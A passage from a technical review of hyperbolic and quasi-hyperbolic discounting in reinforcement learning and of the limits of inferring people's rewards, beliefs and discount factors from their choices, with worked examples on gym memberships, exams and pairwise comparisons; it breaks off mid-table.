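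A similar idea appeared earlier in neuroscience, when Kurth-Nelson and Redish proposed in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009) that the brain might contain many small exponential discounters whose combined behaviour is hyperbolic. Their model sampled among these discounters, whereas Fedus and colleagues take a weighted average of the Q-values. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) move further from human discounting by letting the program learn different weights for different states, so that it can adapt its horizon to the task.

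Quasi-hyperbolic discounting needs only two learners, one with γ = δ and weight β, and a completely myopic one with γ = 0 and weight 1 − β. In the deadline example, the first learner's value for writing on day 1 is 13 and the second's is −1, so their weighted sum is 0.4 × 13 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, as in the table.

An exact hyperbola needs infinitely many learners, so Fedus and colleagues approximate the integral with a finite sum. With k = 1, ten learners with γ = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 approximate it well at short delays. Together they give a reward nine steps away a weight of 0.096, close to the correct 0.1. At 99 steps they give 0.0006 instead of 0.01, because even the learner with the highest γ discounts the reward almost to zero. Fedus and colleagues reduce this error by putting more of their learners at high discount factors.

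A more serious difficulty is that the averaging is exact only if all the learners evaluate the same policy. In standard Q-learning, each learner's update uses the next action that is best under its own discount factor. In the earlier gym example, where the hyperbolic agent has k = 1, learners with γ above 8/15 evaluate a membership as if the member will exercise, and learners with a lower γ evaluate it as if the member will go home. Averaging their Q-values makes buying a membership worth 1.76, more than any single plan is worth to the agent. At the gym door, the average for exercising is −1, so the agent buys a membership and then goes home, like the naive agent. If every learner instead evaluates what the agent will do at the door, which is to go home, buying is worth −1 and the agent stays at home, like the sophisticated agent. The same learners can therefore produce either agent, depending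 on which next action the update rule uses, and the discount function doesn't determine that choice.

The first experiment of Fedus and colleagues could not expose this difficulty, because their agent makes only one decision. In a simulated environment called Pathworld, it chooses among paths, where path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. On each run, the agent faces a constant but unknown risk of dying at every step. Averaging over exponential learners estimated the value of the paths almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best agent with a single γ. This comparison favoured the method, because the researchers drew the risk from the distribution that makes hyperbolic discounting correct. When they drew it from a uniform distribution instead, the error was 0.235 for averaging and 0.266 for the best single γ.

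They then tested the method on 19 Atari video games, where it beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14. A version that learned all the Q-functions but chose its actions by exponential discounting did just as well. The improvement therefore came from learning about several horizons at once, which gave the neural network a better internal representation of the game, and not from acting hyperbolically.

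### Adding a clock

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, object that Fedus and colleagues' agent has a static policy, so it always takes the same action in the same state. Moghimi and colleagues agree, because an agent that maximises hyperbolically discounted reward as judged from the start must keep track of time, as the resolute agent does.

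Moghimi and colleagues fix this by changing the learners' weights during the episode. At time t, the program multiplies the original weight of the learner with discount factor γ by γᵗ, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Weight gradually shifts to the patient learners. With k = 1, the weighted average of the discount factors is 1/2 at the start and 10/11 after nine steps. These match the ratios between successive hyperbolic weights given earlier. At the gym door, the agent now goes in, as the resolute agent does.

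This version scored higher than the static one in 39 of 50 Atari games, by a median of 18 per cent, with three training runs per game. The static agent still scored lower when the researchers gave it the time as an input, so the gain came from the changing weights and not just from the extra information. This is good evidence that a fixed hyperbolic objective needs a policy that depends on time. It is not evidence about whether people follow such a policy, because Atari scores do not measure how closely an agent resembles a person.

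A static policy can produce the familiar kind of preference reversal, so Schultheis and colleagues' objection that it fails to model reversals over time is weaker than it looks for modelling people. In Thaler's apple example, the state includes how long it is until the apples arrive, so a static hyperbolic agent can still switch from the pair to the single apple. But it can't choose differently in the same state just because more time has passed since the start.

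That second kind of change is what Schultheis and colleagues model. They work in continuous time and treat the discount function S(t) as the probability that the task is still running at time t. The value of state x at time t is the expected reward from then on, with each later time τ weighted by S(τ)/S(t). For a single action the equation for the best policy reads, in outline:

α(t) V(x,t) = reward rate + change in V as the clock advances + expected change in V as the state moves

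where α(t) = −S′(t)/S(t) is the hazard rate, and the agent picks the action that makes the right-hand side largest. The left-hand side is the value the agent expects to lose per unit of time because the task may end. Under exponential discounting α is constant, V doesn't depend on the clock and the middle term disappears. Under hyperbolic discounting α falls as time passes.

Schultheis and colleagues solve the equation with a neural network that represents V. They train the network to reduce the squared difference between the equation's two sides at randomly sampled states and times. The weights of the standard hyperbola have no finite sum, so their experiments use the steeper form (1 + t/b)⁻ᵃ with a above 1.

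In one of these, a simulated agent receives an income that it can either spend immediately or bank to earn interest. It spends at first and begins to invest once the risk of termination seems low enough. In the other, the agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby and a large one further off. It first goes to the small reward, stays there for a while, and then leaves for the large one. Schultheis and colleagues call both changes preference reversals, but they run in the opposite direction from the human ones. The person the hyperbolic model is meant to describe intends to start saving next year and then spends the money when next year comes, whereas this agent starts out impatient and becomes more patient. The agent is resolute, or equivalently it learns from survival, and it never regrets its original plan.

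### Estimating the discount function from choices

The same paper also works backwards from behaviour to discounting, taking the reward as given, unlike standard IRL. The data are the times at which a person switches from one action to another. The old action has the higher Q-value just before a switch and the new one has it just after, so the two Q-values must be equal at the switch. The program searches for the discount parameters that bring them as close as possible across all the recorded switches.

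Suppose a resolute agent can always choose between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later. It takes the 2 at first and switches to the 3 when S(t+1)/S(t) reaches 2/3. With a standard hyperbola this happens when k = 1/(2 − t), so an agent who switches at t = 1 has k = 1, and a more patient one who switches at t = 0.5 has k = 2/3. The inferred k depends heavily on the assumed rewards. An observer who mistook the later reward for a 4 would infer k = 2 instead of 2/3 from the switch at t = 0.5.

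Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated switching times with added random noise. Across a grid of possible parameter values, the mismatch was smallest near the true ones, and its slope mostly pointed towards them. This shows that the method works for agents that fit its assumptions: they know the dynamics, always choose optimally and discount from a fixed starting time. A naive person instead discounts from the current moment at every step. In the example above, a naive person with k = 1 would take the 2 every time and never switch, so the program would have no switching times to work with. The researchers left experiments on people for future work.

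### When the rewards are also uncertain

Moghimi and colleagues combine general discounting with risk aversion. One of their measures, entropic risk, gives an uncertain total G the value −(1/b) log E[exp(−bG)], where a larger b means more risk aversion. With b = 0.5, an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth 1.37, although its average is 5, so the agent would rather have a sure 2.

Now suppose both options are one step away and the agent discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5. The sure reward becomes 1, and the gamble becomes an even chance of 0 or 5, which is worth 1.23. The agent now prefers the gamble, because discounting has shrunk the stakes and it is less averse to risk when the stakes are small. If it evaluates the choice again when the time comes, it takes the sure 2, so its preference reverses even though its discounting is exponential.

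To avoid such changes of mind, Moghimi and colleagues judge every choice by the agent's preferences at time zero. The state has to record the time and the rewards so far (the "stock"), because a risk-averse agent may choose differently after a good start than after a bad one. They prove that, with these additions, backward induction finds the best policy over a known, finite horizon for a broad class of risk measures and any discount function that never increases.

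Over an infinite horizon, the stakes shrink until the agent is almost risk-neutral about the distant future, so it can follow its true preferences up to some date and then switch to a risk-neutral policy with exponential discounting. For entropic risk, the loss from switching is at most bΔ²D²/8, where Δ is the range of possible rewards and D is the total weight on everything after the switch. Standard hyperbolic discounting makes D infinite, so the modeller first has to cap the ratio of each weight to the previous one at a value below 1.

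Moghimi and colleagues illustrate the combination with a simulated investor who can pay 100 for one goal halfway through a period and 150 for another at the end. If the later goal is twice as valuable and the period is long, a risk-neutral hyperbolic investor takes the early goal substantially more often than an exponential one does. Strongly risk-averse investors take the early goal when they can anyway, so their discounting makes less difference. Moghimi and colleagues call the hyperbolic investor's behaviour preference reversal, but impatience is a better word because the investor follows a single plan from the start.

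### A one-step recursion that loses the reversal

A clock or a large set of learners complicates the program, so a single equation linking one step to the next would be attractive. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) points out that such recursions let an algorithm update its estimates whatever the span of time involved, but that the standard one allows only exponential discounting. In 2010 William Alexander and Joshua Brown had proposed a non-linear recursion for hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest form it is

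V = (r + V′)/(1 + kV′)

where r is the immediate reward and V′ is the value of the next state. No variable for time appears in it. The value itself does that job, since a low V′ suggests that the reward is far away, and the formula then discounts less.

For a single reward, the recursion does give a curve that looks hyperbolic. On any step without a reward, taking reciprocals turns it into 1/V = 1/V′ + k. Each step of delay adds k, so D steps before a reward of r

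1/V = 1/r + kD, or V = r/(1 + kDr)

The test is whether this produces preference reversals, which both hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic models predict, as *It will be worth it, in the end* (2026) illustrates. Compare a reward r₁ after D steps with a larger reward r₂ that comes g steps later:

1/V₂ − 1/V₁ = 1/r₂ − 1/r₁ + kg

D has dropped out, so the agent prefers the same reward from a distance as it does close up, and its preference can never reverse. In the apple example with k = 2 per day, one apple today is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 0.4. A year earlier they are worth 1/731 and 1/732.5, so the agent still prefers the single apple, whereas a true hyperbolic discounter would choose to wait for two.

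The simple form also discounts large rewards more steeply than small ones. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, explain that the full model corrects this by dividing kV′ by a scaling factor r̄, equal to the reward expected on that trial:

V = (r + V′)/(1 + kV′/r̄)

Preference reversals return if r̄ equals the reward of the option under evaluation, because the formula then becomes the standard hyperbola, V = r/(1 + kD). If both options share one r̄, the factor only rescales k, and the agent still can't reverse its preference. In the 2010 version, r̄ was the total reward available during a trial, so two options offered on the same trial would share it.

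That may explain a dispute over precommitment. Kurth-Nelson and Redish reported that Alexander and Brown's model, unlike their own, could not precommit to a larger, later reward. Zarr and colleagues replied that it could in unpublished simulations, once r̄ stood for the reward remaining on the trial. After the agent commits to one option, only that option's reward remains, which restores the standard hyperbola. The change may well work, but the model must then track which rewards are still available, and the recursion no longer depends only on the next state's value.

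Ordinary hyperbolic discounting values a sequence of rewards as the sum of its parts, but in the recursion each reward affects how steeply the agent discounts the others. Zarr and colleagues compared the two approaches by asking 25 people, mostly students, to choose between hypothetical money now and three later payments of $1,000. Discounting each payment separately fitted the answers significantly better than the recursion did. The answers were noisy, and plain exponential discounting was the best model for seven of the 25, more than any other model. A version of the recursion with an additional exponent, which let discounting vary with the size of the reward, wasn't the best model for any participant.

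### A game between present and future selves

None of these methods is designed to find the sophisticated agent's policy in an open-ended task. That policy is an equilibrium of the game with one player for each step, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own action while all later players keep to the policy. In the deadline example, we can find it by working back from day 4, but an open-ended task has no last day to start from.

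Such a game may have several equilibria, or none if the players cannot randomise. There is none, for example, for Skalse and Abate's agent that can neither always take the small reward nor always set off for the large one. In *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, Cao and Wang (2026) prove that an equilibrium exists for a wide class of problems if the players can randomise, even with infinitely many states, unbounded rewards and preferences that depend on the starting date or state.

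The proof first gives every player an entropy bonus, weighted by λ, for choosing randomly. Each player then has exactly one best response to the others, the Boltzmann policy, which changes smoothly as the later players' behaviour changes. Any guess about the value of later behaviour implies a Boltzmann policy, and the value of following that policy becomes a new guess. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that for some guess the new one is identical, and the policy it implies is an equilibrium of the game with the bonus. As λ shrinks to zero, a sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original game.

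The theorem requires discount weights with a finite sum, so it covers quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ below 1 but not the standard hyperbola.

Once an equilibrium is known to exist, the natural way to find it is to repeat the procedure, using each result as the next guess. Cao and Wang prove that this converges exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium if discounting is strong enough relative to λ. A smaller λ brings the game closer to the original one, but the guarantee then requires stronger discounting.

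With weak discounting, the algorithm can fail to converge even in a tiny problem. In Cao and Wang's example, an agent is stuck in a bad state, such as an unpleasant job, with a reward of −2 per step. At each step it chooses a probability a of leaving for good, which lowers that step's reward by a further 4a. The discount function is close to the quasi-hyperbolic one with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, and λ is 0.01. If the agent expects its later selves to stay, it expects to lose about 50.7 from the next step on, so it leaves now. If it expects them to leave immediately, it expects to lose only about 3.04 from the next step on, less than the 4 it would lose by leaving now, so it stays. Each guess leads to the other, so the algorithm alternates between them forever.

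With the entropy bonus, the game still has exactly one equilibrium, in which the cost from tomorrow is just under 4 and the agent leaves with an average probability of about 0.49 per step. The algorithm doesn't converge to it because each pass multiplies a small error by more than ten. The problem is in the algorithm rather than the model of the person, but anyone who stopped it after a fixed number of passes would report either instant resignation or near-permanent procrastination. Cao and Wang contrast this with a result of Huang, Yu and Zhang, also from 2026, that a similar method does converge in continuous-time problems with a fixed end.

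All of this assumes known dynamics. Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, learn an equilibrium from experience in continuous time with a fixed end. They avoid the entropy bonus, which can distort the solution, and use policies that pick one definite action. Their algorithm alternates between two stages:

1. It holds fixed a set of auxiliary functions, which describe how the agent at each date and state values later outcomes. These functions change the reward in such a way that the problem becomes an ordinary, time-consistent one, and the algorithm improves the policy by following the gradient of its value.
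2. It holds the new policy fixed and updates the auxiliary functions until they match the outcomes that this policy produces.

Guo and colleagues prove that the repeated updates in the second stage converge, but they do not prove that the whole algorithm does. In practice, the algorithm came close to the known equilibria of two financial problems. The first was a portfolio problem with a trade-off between average return and variance, where 10,000 training episodes were enough. In the second, an investor with non-exponential discounting tries to track a target, and the learned policies varied noticeably more between training runs than they did under exponential discounting.

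With the right reward, an ordinary optimiser in the first stage behaves like a sophisticated agent, but that reward includes the auxiliary functions, which depend on the agent's own future policy and on the dynamics. Like the modal reward for the gym contract, it is available only after the program has computed what the agent will do, and it must be recalculated if the environment changes. The first stage therefore does not show that reward design alone is enough.

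## Why behaviour cannot separate reward, beliefs, discounting and planning

To simulate a person with a preference for the present, a modeller must specify a reward function, a discount function, beliefs, and whether the person is naive or sophisticated. Someone studying a real person starts with only that person's choices. Many combinations of these components lead to the same choices, and further observation doesn't always narrow them down.

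### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows the environment and a person's policy, which is exactly what the person would do in every state. More data would add nothing, because the observer can already predict every action. The observer must still split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

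Any reward function can be part of such a pair. The observer only has to combine it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. The sophisticated agent from the gym example stays at home, and would skip the exercise if it somehow had a membership. At least five pairs produce this policy:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated hyperbolic discounting | −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits | The person wants the benefits but foresees giving up |
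| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does the best thing |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does the worst thing |
| Produces this policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic discounting with every reward's sign reversed | 1 for buying, 16 for exercising, −30 for the benefits | The person dreads the benefits but plans as if they were welcome |

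Few people would believe the last four descriptions, but nothing in the behaviour counts against them.

The binding contract distinguished this agent from its exponential copy, but it doesn't help if the planner can be anything. The observer can then let the state record which gym is on offer, extend the policy to cover the contract, and rebuild every row of the table from the larger policy. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this ambiguity with a more familiar one in IRL, which an observer could resolve by watching an optimal agent under all possible dynamics.

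An assistant that tries to help a person despite this ambiguity risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose the assistant has to choose between two options, each worth between −1 and 1 to the person. The worst possible loss is 2, which happens if it picks an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. Choosing at random reduces the loss in that case to 1 on average.

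### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

A program that contains a planner and a reward needs only a few more instructions to apply the planner to the reward and output the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Given the policy, a few instructions are also enough to define a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. That pair is therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be, as are the pair that always takes the lowest reward and the pair with no preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann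 call all three degenerate.

Reversing the signs is a short operation too, so the true explanation and its mirror image in the last row are almost equally simple. An assistant that gave both equal probability would expect every plan to be worth 0 to the person, so it would have no reason to choose one plan over another.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of their behaviour would have to specify the size of the error for each product and explain why it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even in one person over time.

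This evidence is only suggestive. People's brains may compute something like a reward and a plan, and there might then be no shorter description of their behaviour than the true pair. But the degenerate pairs would be equally short, so simplicity would still not identify the true one. The main result doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Which pair is simplest depends on the programming language. The true pair would be simplest in a language that gave it a one-character name, but designing such a language would require assuming which pair is true. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign have short programs.

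Several replies propose a different measure of simplicity:

- **Count computing time as well as length.** This penalises the pair that takes the highest reward, because its planner runs the policy once for every action it compares. It doesn't penalise the pair with no preferences, which runs the policy only once. The other pair can also become faster if its planner may read the reward's program, notice that it contains the policy, and run the policy directly.
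- **Limit the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone.** Each degenerate pair has either a trivial reward or a trivial planner, so some of them pass either test.
- **Require the reward and the planner to be about equally complex.** This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it should still allow mixtures, such as a person who has no preferences in half of all states and takes the highest reward in the rest.

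Armstrong and Mindermann object that most people who suggest balancing the complexity of the planner and the reward want to escape the result, and have no independent reason to expect the two to be equally complex. They don't prove that every such rule fails.

A more promising reply is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, which Bob can beat only with four tens. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because four tens are unlikely. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. She calls in both cases because her reward and her expectation are both reversed. If Alice were a computer program, we could read its code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if we know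 what the variables in the code stand for, and for a human Alice we would need to know the same about states of her brain.

We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people's goals affect their behaviour. These assumptions, which they call normative, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some of these beliefs.

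This ambiguity does not matter if the goal is only to predict behaviour. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that if two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, and either can be used for prediction.

The theorem limits what anyone can infer without assumptions. A weak assumption, which most researchers would readily make, is enough to rule out the possibility that a person always does the worst thing. The more important practical question is how much remains uncertain under much stronger assumptions.

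### A known planner still leaves the reward open

Skalse and Abate assume that the observer of a person acting in an episodic MDP knows everything except the reward. The observer knows the dynamics, the discount function, the coefficient α in the Boltzmann rule, whether the person is naive or sophisticated, and how often the person takes each action in each state.

The Boltzmann rule reveals the differences between the Q-values in a state but not their level, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only source of ambiguity. Two rewards produce the same behaviour in a sophisticated person exactly when some function Φ of the state satisfies

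Q₂(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) − Φ(s) for every state and action

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the sophisticated Q-functions for the two rewards. The same holds for naive people and naive Q-functions. With exponential discounting, this condition gives ordinary potential shaping. With other discount functions, there is no simple formula for the new reward, but a program can find one for any choice of Φ by working back from the end of the episode.

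In the gym example, let Φ be 30 in the state where the person enjoys the benefits and 0 in all other states. The reward for the benefits falls from 30 to 0. Exercising must keep its Q-value of −1 at the gym door, so its reward becomes −1. A sophisticated person's reward for buying a membership stays at −1. A naive person's reward for buying rises to 1, because they no longer plan to exercise and need another reason to buy.

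| | True rewards | Alternative if the person is sophisticated | Alternative if the person is naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best plan with γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Stay at home | Buy and go home |

Each alternative leads to exactly the same choices as the true rewards, including the mistakes. But if an assistant predicts what the person would do with steadier discounting, each column gives a different prediction.

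A more general choice of Φ shows why. If Φ is x in the final state, the reward for the benefits becomes 30 − x and the reward for exercising becomes −16 + x/2. At the gym door, the hyperbolic person values exercising at

−16 + x/2 + (30 − x)/2 = −1

whatever x is. With γ = 0.9, exercising is worth

−16 + x/2 + 0.9(30 − x) = 11 − 0.4x

which is negative if x is above 27.5. The x disappears only if γ is 1/2, the weight that the person gives to a reward one step away.

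Skalse and Abate prove that if d(1) differs from γ, the same problem arises in nearly every episodic environment. For every reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour in the observed person but has different optimal policies under γ. The environment only has to be non-trivial, which roughly means that some choice of action affects the chance of reaching some state before the end. The result also holds for resolute people. If d(1) equals γ but the two discount functions differ at some longer delay within the longest possible episode, Skalse and Abate prove only that the problem arises in some environment.

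These theorems show that a misleading reward exists, but they don't show that it is plausible. In the gym example, the benefits would have to be worth less than 2.5 instead of 30, and an observer who knew that most people value their health might reject that. The theorems also place no limits on the reward and cover only one environment at a time. They don't cover endless tasks, psychological effects such as the risk attitudes in prospect theory, or observers who assume the wrong discount function. There is still no exact description of the ambiguity for resolute people, whose choices can depend on the time.

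Some predictions for new conditions don't depend on x. If the gym doubles its fee, the sophisticated person's Q-value for buying falls from −1 to −2, and with α = 1 the probability of buying falls from 0.27 to 0.12, whichever reward is true. Rawat and Rust report that econometricians have found classes of questions they can answer without knowing the exact reward.

### Adding the discount factor and beliefs

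Economists often face a harder version of the problem, in which the discount factor and the person's beliefs are also unknown. Rawat and Rust credit several papers with showing that choices alone can't identify rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together, including one by Rust in 1994 and one by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. They explain that in an MDP with 10 states and 3 actions, the choice probabilities supply only 20 independent numbers, while the modeller wants to find 30 rewards, 270 independent transition probabilities and a discount factor.

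Modellers usually deal with this by assuming most of these. If they assume that people's beliefs are correct, they can estimate the transition probabilities from what actually happens. If they also assume a discount factor, 30 rewards remain. Assuming the reward for one "anchor" action in each state leaves 20 unknown rewards to match the 20 numbers. van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor by fixing the average reward that some reference policy would earn in each state. They also set the scale of the rewards by convention, because doubling every reward and halving α leaves the choices unchanged.

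Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor can produce a model that fits the observed behaviour perfectly but gives wrong predictions elsewhere. They describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the anchor was a reward of 0 for giving up the story. That seems reasonable for a reader with other things to do, but a gym member who leaves early and feels guilty does not get a reward of 0 for going home. The gym example also has no obvious anchor in its final state, where the only action is to enjoy the benefits. To set one, the modeller would have to know that the benefits are worth 30, which is the value in dispute.

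Choices can also reveal the discount factor if people have correct beliefs and their rewards meet certain restrictions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 paper by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that proved this. A natural restriction is that some variable affects the future but not the present reward.

The student who chooses between studying and watching a film can illustrate the idea. With α = 1, the logarithm of the odds of studying is

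(weight on the exam) × (value of passing) × (increase in the chance of passing) − (value of the film)

Suppose studying helps more with some exams than with others, and this doesn't affect how enjoyable the film is. The modeller can then measure how strongly the log odds of studying respond to the increase in the chance of passing. If γ is 0.9 and passing is worth 10, the response is 9 when the reward for passing is one step away and 8.1 when it is two steps away. The ratio of 8.1 to 9 gives the discount factor, 0.9. This works only if the student knows these chances, and if passing and films are worth the same whatever the date of the exam.

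Present bias makes identification harder. For a quasi-hyperbolic student with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the responses are 6.3 and 5.67. Their ratio is still 0.9, and an exponential student who thought passing was worth only 7 would respond in the same way. To separate β from the value of passing, the modeller also needs a choice in which the same reward arrives immediately. The response would be 10 for the present-biased student and 7 for the exponential one. Even this wouldn't show whether the student is naive or sophisticated, because a single choice doesn't depend on what the student expects to do later. Asking whether the student would pay for a commitment could reveal that.

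Comparing people may also help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors. A modeller applying this to ordinary people would have to find some who want the same things but plan over different horizons.

### What other evidence can add, and at what price

In some tasks, the modeller can reasonably assume that the reward is known, as Reddy and colleagues did when they inferred people's beliefs from how they played a video game. Rawat and Rust describe a similar study of professional tennis players. The researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they also had to limit the form that servers' beliefs could take. They could then infer what servers believe about how serve direction affects their chances, and they concluded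 that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve suboptimally. If a player was also trying to save energy or hide a favourite serve, the researchers would mistake that aim for a false belief.

Watching the same person in several environments can identify the reward if the planner is known. Cao and colleagues proved that, for an entropy-regularised exponential maximiser, two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant. In the gym example, a hyperbolic person's reward can also be identified this way. With the rewards that depend on x, a sophisticated person values the binding contract at 1 − x/12, so how often the person signs it reveals x. With α = 1, the person signs with probability 0.73 under the true rewards and 0.18 under the alternative in the table.

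However, the environments have to differ enough. If the observer's estimate of the value of signing is wrong by 0.1, the estimate of x is wrong by 1.2. If the gym enforces the contract in only 5 per cent of cases, the value of signing is −1 + 0.05(2 − x/12), and the same error makes the estimate of x wrong by 24. Rawat and Rust cite a similar result, a 2024 theorem that bounds the error in the estimated reward by how much the environments' dynamics differ. The method also assumes that the person has the same reward and planner in every environment and correctly understands each one.

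A researcher who suspects false beliefs could ask people what they believe, but this helps only if they report their beliefs accurately and act on them. In the pit example, the walker took the short path with probability 0.88, which could mean that the walker enjoys falling in or doesn't expect to. If the walker believes the risk of falling is 0.1 and reports it accurately, the observer can work out that the pit is worth −20 to the walker. If the walker instead reports 0.2, the observer will wrongly conclude that the pit is worth −5.

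People can also say directly what they want. This avoids having to infer a long-term plan from each action, but it still requires a model of how people answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order changed people's answers about their values. They also describe experiments in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about which choice was rational and sometimes changed the participants' minds. A modeller who relies on stated preferences must therefore decide which answer to trust when a person's answers conflict.

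### Comparisons made with limited attention

Many AI companies learn people's preferences by showing them two answers and asking which is better. The standard model of these comparisons is the Boltzmann rule with two options, usually called the Bradley–Terry model, in which a nearly even split means that the two answers are almost equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that it can also mean that people didn't notice an important difference. Xing models the log odds of choosing the first answer as

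default tendency + attention × (difference in value)

where both attention and the default tendency can vary between comparisons. A default might be a habit of choosing the first answer or the more familiar format.

If defaults are unrestricted, any set of values for the answers can explain the data. Without defaults, any set of values that ranks each compared pair in the observed order can still explain the data, because attention can be adjusted to fit the rest.

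If we fit the standard model anyway, it can even rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose answers A, B and C are really worth 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent of the time, and B to C 88 per cent of the time, because B's advantage over C is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair. But if all three pairs are equally common, the standard model ranks B above A, because the strong preference for B over C raises B's score more than the weak preference for A over B lowers it.

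Xing looked for signs of this problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. After excluding ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 models. If each model had a single score, the log odds around any closed loop of comparisons would sum to zero, apart from chance. In the data, 4.2 per cent of the variation did not fit such scores, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where only chance caused misfit (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and Xing notes that it could come from pooling votes from different people on different prompts rather than from limited attention.

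Response times may help distinguish a close call from an unnoticed difference. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This was a test of perception with a correct answer, so it doesn't show that response times work as well for preferences.

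### People who are still learning

A person who is still learning what they like reveals even less about their preferences. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, how much an observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

A "no-regret" learner's average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can find good actions by copying what the learner did last. But the paper proves that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the rewards, however long the observer watches. For example, someone who tries several kinds of film and settles on thrillers may like comedies almost as much, or not at all.

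The paper also considers a learner who follows the Boltzmann rule, using estimates that converge to the true values. This learner keeps making mistakes, and an observer can use their frequency to infer how much the options differ in value. With α = 1, a viewer who values thrillers at 3 and comedies at 1 will eventually choose comedies 12 per cent of the time, or 48 per cent if comedies are worth 2.9. The paper proves that an observer who knows α and fixes the sum of the rewards can recover them from these frequencies. The extra information comes from the assumption that worse mistakes are rarer. An observer who made this assumption about a viewer who watches comedies just for variety would infer the wrong rewards.

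### Predicting behaviour when beliefs are hidden

Knowing an agent's reward may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the agent always maximises its expected reward, that the observer can see the reward, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it is observed. The observer still cannot see the agent's model of why those effects occur.

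In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 helps 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 helps 40 per cent, so the system chooses treatment 1. Suppose all patients also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree on everything in the original data, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. With the new drug, the first model predicts success rates of 80 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 per cent for treatment 0. The second predicts 40 per cent for treatment 1 and 80 per cent for treatment 0. The system's past choices don't reveal which model it uses, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose when patients take the drug.

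Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action under this kind of change. Ruling one out is easier when the new condition was already common in the original data. In the example, only 40 per cent of patients had the better blood pressure before the new drug, so the observer can conclude only that the system expects treatment 1's success rate to be between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than treatment 0's.

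## What it costs to infer rewards with the wrong model of the person

Several rewards can fit a person's behaviour even when an observer knows exactly how the person plans. Observers rarely know this, and a bias they fail to model distorts the reward they infer.

### More data, worse estimate

The myopic student from the earlier example values a film at 2 and passing the exam at 10, but discounts with γ = 0.3. With α = 1, this student watches the film on 69 per cent of evenings. Suppose an observer knows everything except the discount factor and whether passing is worth 10 or 2, which the observer considers equally likely. The observer sees the student choose the film on seven evenings out of ten.

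| Discount factor the observer assumes | Probability the observer now gives to the true value, 10 |
|---|---|
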